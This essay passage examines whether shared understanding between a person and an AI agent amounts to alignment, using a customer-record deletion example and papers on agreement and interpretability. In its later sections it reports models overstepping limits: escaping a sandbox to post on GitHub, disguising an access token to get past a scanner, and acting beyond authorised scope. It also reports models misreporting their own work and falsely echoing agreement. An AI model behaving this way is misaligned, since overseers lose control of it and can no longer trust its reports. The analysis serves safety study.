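| Nobody can undo it, or it harms outsiders | Deleting customer records for good | All of the above with 299 random cases; a full trial on a copy; comparison with an independent record; a colleague who sorts from the written rule alone |

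Planting errors is worth the effort when the manager expects to rely repeatedly on what the agent says, regardless of each job's size. Teaching by example suits rules that neither the manager nor the agent can write down. Reading internal states is a job for developers, at least for now.

For the permanent deletion, the manager could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the standard before seeing any results. She might accept disagreement on 1 per cent of records, and no deletion at all of a customer who has bought something within two years.
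2. Make the job less dangerous if that is cheap. Moving the records to an archive for 90 days before deleting them may save more trouble than any test.
3. List the kinds of customer that could cause an argument, such as telephone buyers, people with refunds and anyone in a legal dispute. Ask a colleague from another department to add to the list.
4. Sort the sample separately from the agent, working from invoices where possible, and compare.
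5. Run the query on a copy and match the resulting list against two years of invoices.
6. Keep the query that passed, and repeat the checks if anyone changes it, the database or the model.

The random sample and the trial run both test the same query, so she can't multiply their likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent. The comparison with invoices adds more, because it can show that she and the agent are both wrong. If even one telephone customer is on the deletion list, the job has failed the standard she wrote in step 1, even if the other 4,199 names are right. She then has to correct the rule and draw a new sample.

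## If an AI shares our understanding, is it therefore aligned?

Suppose the agent passes the manager's whole protocol. She and the agent separately sort 299 customers without a mismatch, and the trial run deletes nobody with a recent invoice. She now has good evidence that the agent means what she means by "inactive". This does not establish that the agent is aligned, which means, roughly, that it does what people want or ought to want. Several groups of researchers treat mutual understanding or agreement as part of alignment, but a system can understand people very well and still not do what they want.

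### What the agent could be aligned with

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and found that researchers often use words such as "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably. They distinguish six goals, which could lead to six different results in the office:

| The AI does | In the office, it might |
|---|---|
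| what I instruct | delete "inactive customers", on some reading of the words |
| what I intend | delete customers who have bought nothing for two years |
| what my behaviour shows I prefer | delete the kinds of record she has deleted before |
| what I would want if I were rational and informed | archive the records, because she will want them in December |
| what is in my interest | keep anything she will need for an audit |
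| what people morally ought to do | keep records that a customer needs for a complaint |

The checks on held-out cases test whether the agent knows what she intends, but not whether it knows what she would want in December, which she hasn't thought about herself. Shen and colleagues choose the last goal, human values as individuals or society define them. An agent could therefore share her concept of "inactive" exactly and still not be aligned by their definition.

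Shen and colleagues' own proposal, bidirectional alignment, has two halves. "Aligning AI to humans" means building what people specify into the training and steering of AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. They want both because people's aims change as they use AI, so developers cannot collect those aims just once. Understanding is one part of this continuing process, and they don't claim that it is enough.

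### A model that explains itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, focus on people's understanding of AI. Interpretability research studies how models work, usually by inspecting their internal calculations. Kim and colleagues propose that the model also teach people about itself. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in a conversation of many turns, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. They imagine extending the AlphaZero experiment with a tutor that finds out what a grandmaster can almost do and designs puzzles at that level.

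This method requires a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive, and that inspection may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the method with inspection, though this is so far only a proposal. Researchers could question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, and a deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with those changes.

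The method is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of it and every conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could end by writing a summary, like meeting notes, that people could check and share. But the manager's trouble began with a summary she had checked, so someone would still have to test whether readers and the model apply it the same way.

### A good partner in conversation

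*Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, by Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), is about whether language models follow the norms of human conversation. Speakers must track common ground, repair misunderstandings and remember what question they are trying to answer. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and one says her knee hurts, she is asking for somewhere close. If the other friend offers sympathy and suggests a place across town, he has missed her request even though he understood the sentence.

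Sterken and Kirkpatrick doubt that current models can fully meet this standard. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, which a long conversation may exceed. They think keeping a conversation coherent can conflict with avoiding "context collapse", in which audiences with different norms merge into one. They also argue that instructions written in advance are a poor substitute for a context that speakers build together, and that training a model to keep a fixed character limits how well it can adapt. They say these limits may be fundamental, but the ledger that Chen and colleagues built suggests that software outside the model can make up for some of them.

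They treat conversational alignment as a safety matter, since a misunderstanding in medicine or law can do harm, but they distinguish it from ethical alignment. An AI can understand people well and still act unethically towards them. A successful swindler, for example, usually understands his victim's hints, worries and unstated assumptions better than an honest salesman does.

### Aumann's theorem

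Another line of work defines alignment as agreement and tries to calculate what reaching it requires. It builds on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with a common prior, meaning that they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world. Each then learns something different and arrives at a new probability, or posterior, for some event $E$. The first person's posterior is $a$ and the second's is $b$. If the posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, know that the other knows them, and so on without end, then $a = b$.

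To prove this, let $M$ be the smallest set of states that contains the true one and is common knowledge between them. $M$ divides into groups of states that the first person cannot tell apart. Her posterior must be $a$ in every group, because it is common knowledge that it is $a$. Averaging over the groups gives $P(E \mid M) = a$. The same reasoning for the second person gives $P(E \mid M) = b$. Since they share the prior $P$, $a = b$.

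In the office, $E$ might be that a certain lapsed customer will buy again. The manager and the agent both start from a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The agent sees that the customer has not logged in, which is four times as common among customers who never return. That lowers its odds to 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06. The manager remembers a friendly phone call, which is 16 times as common among customers who do return, so her odds rise to 4 to 1, or 0.8. They then tell each other their probabilities. Because each knows where the other started, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must be. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both reach odds of

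$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} \times 16 = 1,$$

which is a probability of 0.5. They agree without ever mentioning the login or the phone call.

This depends on the common prior. If the agent had started from 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same evidence would leave the manager at 0.5 and the agent at 0.8, and further talk would not lead them to agree.

It also requires honest reports. Suppose the agent hears the manager say 0.8 and, because its training favours agreement, replies that it had also arrived at 0.8. She treats this as a second piece of evidence as strong as her own, and her odds rise to $\frac{1}{4} \times 16 \times 16 = 64$, a probability of 0.98. If the agent then says 0.98 too, the transcript shows complete agreement, even though their combined evidence supports a probability of 0.5.

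Even when every condition holds, the theorem concerns only beliefs, so two parties can agree and still have conflicting aims. For example, a burglar and a householder may agree exactly on when the house will be empty.

### Alignment as agreement within a tolerance

Scott Aaronson asked how much conversation such an agreement would take, and concluded in *The Complexity of Agreement* that complexity is not a major barrier. Two agents with a common prior can bring their estimates within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by exchanging on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, that is on the order of 2,000 messages, however many states the world could be in.

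Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior, because we can't expect an AI to start with the same beliefs as every person on every task. He describes each task $j$ by a function $f_j$ that gives every possible state a value between 0 and 1. For the deletion job, it could measure how satisfactory a given state of the database is. A person $A$ and a robot $R$ are aligned if, on every task,

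$$P\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}_A[f_j] - \mathbb{E}_R[f_j]\,\big| \le \varepsilon_j\Big] > 1 - \delta_j,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A[f_j]$ and $\mathbb{E}_R[f_j]$ are the values that each expects, given its own prior and everything it has learned.

They reach this point by exchanging estimates. Each message allows the receiver to rule out the states in which the sender would have sent a different one. After enough messages, the remaining beliefs must be compatible with a common prior, and Aaronson's method does the rest. If a task has $D$ possible states, Nayebi proves that for one person, one AI and one task the number of messages needed is at most on the order of

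$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term is the large one, because even forty yes/no facts about a customer make more than a trillion states. With $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, the bound becomes $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$, so going from two agents to four multiplies the last term by 128.

These agents have unlimited computing power. When Nayebi gives them limited power and noisy messages, the computation required grows exponentially. His example is a task with only one possible state, a generous tolerance of one half and a common prior. Even then, the number of operations given by his formula has about 26 billion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the universe has about 80.

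The illustration makes agreement look harder than Nayebi has shown it to be. If there is only one possible state and both agents can evaluate it, as he assumes, they agree before they exchange any messages. The enormous number is an upper limit on how long one procedure could take. His minimum for every possible procedure is far lower, on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For one person, one AI and one task, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this minimum is only about six bits. But it grows with the number of tasks and agents, which supports his advice to limit how many tasks we want agreement on.

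For the manager, the assumptions are more important than the costs.

| Assumption | If the AI may not report honestly |
|---|---|
| Both parties are rational and update on evidence (Aumann and Nayebi) | Can still hold, since a liar may be perfectly rational |
| They start with a common prior (Aumann only) | Can still hold, but the person cannot confirm it by asking |
| Both posteriors are common knowledge (Aumann only) | Fails, because the person knows only what the AI reported |
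| Each message follows from what the sender knows (Nayebi) | Fails |
| Any noise in the messages is random and limited (Nayebi) | Fails, because a lie can be systematic |
| Each can sample the other's beliefs (Nayebi) | Fails if the AI's own answers are the only access to them |

In Nayebi's procedure, the receiver uses each message to rule out states. A single false message can lead the receiver to rule out the true state, and later honest messages will not bring it back. Nayebi accepts that uncooperative agents may never reach agreement, and describes his framework as a best case.

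Nayebi's definition also compares only what the parties expect, while alignment concerns what the AI does. The agent might agree with the manager to two decimal places about how bad it would be to delete a paying customer and still delete one. He treats some earlier models of alignment as special cases of his own, including a game played by a person and a robot in which the person's rewards also count as the robot's. Agreement does lead to good behaviour in that game, because the designers have already given the robot the person's goal.

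### Why discussion still matters

Given that goal, there is a good argument for building agreement into alignment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that deleting the records is worth 10 to the manager, and a 20 per cent chance that it will cost her 20. Deleting them at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. If the agent first shows her the list, and she stops it whenever deletion would be a mistake, the average rises to $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. An agent that is unsure what she wants, and treats her reaction as evidence, therefore has a reason to let her correct it. It would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain that it was right.

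Discussion can also change what she wants. If the agent asks whether the firm ever writes to former customers, she may remember the December campaign and choose an archive instead. An agent that carried out her first instruction perfectly would have left her worse off. This is why Shen and colleagues object to treating alignment as static, and it is a strong reason not to reduce alignment to obedience.

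Some safeguards don't depend on agreement, though. A database that blocks the deletion of any customer record with a recent invoice protects those records whether or not the agent understands why. Nayebi similarly suggests passing a model's output through a simpler filter with proven guarantees.

### Posting to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described what happened when the company let staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. One test was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model tried to submit there. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access,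 blocked it, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, got out through it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

This could have begun as a misunderstanding. The model's two sets of instructions conflicted, and it may have thought the contest's rules decided where an entry should go. It may also have forgotten the restriction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. The hour the model spent on the sandbox is harder to explain this way. However it interpreted "only to Slack", it met a barrier and looked for a way past it, whereas earlier models gave up. At best, it treated the barrier as a technical fault.

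Another case from the same account leaves less doubt that the model understood the restriction it was evading. The model was supposed to solve a problem, but it found that other systems had already submitted private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A scanner blocked the attempt when it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while its program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its own reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. If it had misunderstood the scanner's purpose, it would have had no reason to disguise the token.

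I use "disregard" to mean only that a model interprets the limit correctly and acts against it, whatever, if anything, goes on in its mind.

 Misunderstanding, forgetting and disregard call for different remedies, and an investigator who can rerun copies of the session could try to tell them apart:

| | States the limit correctly at the start | States it correctly just before the act | Stops if somebody repeats it |
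|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood | no | no | only if the new wording is clearer |
| Forgot | yes | no | probably |
| Disregarded | yes | yes | not reliably |

The questions have to go to a copy of the model, because asking the original would remind it of the limit. A dishonest model could also pretend not to know. Teachback before the job covers only the first column, so a model that later forgets or disregards the limit would still pass it.

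### The reports about Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation".

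These accounts describe the model's behaviour but not its reasoning, so they don't settle whether it misunderstood its limits. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. Users seldom say exactly how far they want a model to go, so it could misjudge this in good faith. The model's false reports are harder to explain as a misreading of the task, although a model can also lose track of what it has done.

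There is more evidence about the reasoning of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity work and found that it attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model continued even though its instructions ruled out anything not listed. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

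In those runs, the model had understood the limit well enough to state it. The excuse that nobody had forbidden the action is a partial exception because it reinterprets the rule, but that reading is poor if the instructions have just ruled out everything unlisted. AISI pointed out that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. If it did, it may have thought the limits didn't matter there, so we can infer less from the runs about how it would treat real limits.

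OpenAI's own evaluation of the same model was more favourable. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both evaluations may be right, because a model can improve on ordinary programming and get worse on cyberattacks. The reporting problem did not clearly go away in later models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

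Models also fail by taking instructions too literally. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* describes an agent that decided not to send a security alert about possible misbehaviour because its instructions were to review a Slack channel without sending messages. The model followed the wording but probably missed the intention, so a better shared understanding would have helped in this case, though not in the case of the disguised token.

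The record therefore contains both misunderstanding and disregard. Most of it comes from tests designed to find problems or from incidents serious enough to report, so we can't use it to estimate how common either is in everyday use.

### Values that models state and choices they make

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra, also compares models' statements with their choices, but in less dramatic settings. The researchers asked models how far they agreed with values such as loyalty in 12 cultures and on 11 social topics. They then had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it, using about 14,800 actions in all. The choices often did not match the stated values, and the gap varied considerably between models and settings.

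In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han compared four models' answers about general principles with their choices in specific situations. They found that a small change in a prompt's format could often reverse a choice. This looks more like instability than a hidden set of contrary values, and it resembles the cases where models defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it.

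In both studies the models only chose answers, and nobody acted on them. People have a value-action gap too, and psychologists studied it long before anyone tested a model. Still, if the agent tells the manager that it puts customers' privacy first, she should not treat this as a prediction of what it will do when privacy and speed conflict. She would learn more by giving it some cases where the two conflict.

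### When both parties agree on the wrong aim

An agent may understand the manager, agree with her and obey her, and still harm somebody else. Suppose she wants to delete the records of customers who are about to claim refunds, so that they can't prove what they bought. An agent that understands her better will harm them more thoroughly. Shen and colleagues note that intentions can be harmful or unethical, and list this among the weaknesses of aligning AI with them. They also say an AI should be aligned with people who never use it but are affected by it. The customers took no part in the conversation, so agreement between the manager and the agent can't replace theirs.

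Nayebi defines safety relative to what the person prefers, because nobody has found a general definition that everyone accepts. This is reasonable for a mathematical model, but by his criterion an agent that helps her cheat those customers is aligned. A fuller account has to specify whose agreement counts, and Shen and colleagues favour combining the views of different groups fairly.

The person and the AI can also agree because the person gives way. Suppose the manager's estimate of how well permanent deletion would serve her is 0.3 and the agent's is 0.9. Nayebi's condition is met if the agent lowers its estimate to 0.3 or if it persuades her to raise hers to 0.9. He replies that the AI is supposed to align with a function that the person already prefers. But even if her preferences stay fixed, the agent's messages can change her estimate of what would satisfy them.

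Nayebi mentions evidence that language models can talk people out of strongly held beliefs better than other people can. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model was arguing for the truth, but the ability to persuade does not depend on being right. Agentic interpretability might even strengthen that ability, because a model's information about what confuses a user also indicates which arguments she is least able to judge.

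The manager should stay open to changing her mind, because the question about former customers improved her plan. That question stands out because she can check the December campaign in her own calendar. If she writes down what she wants before she talks to the agent, she can see afterwards what has changed and look for the reason. If the only reason she can find is that the agent put its case well, she could ask a colleague to argue the other side before she approves the deletion.
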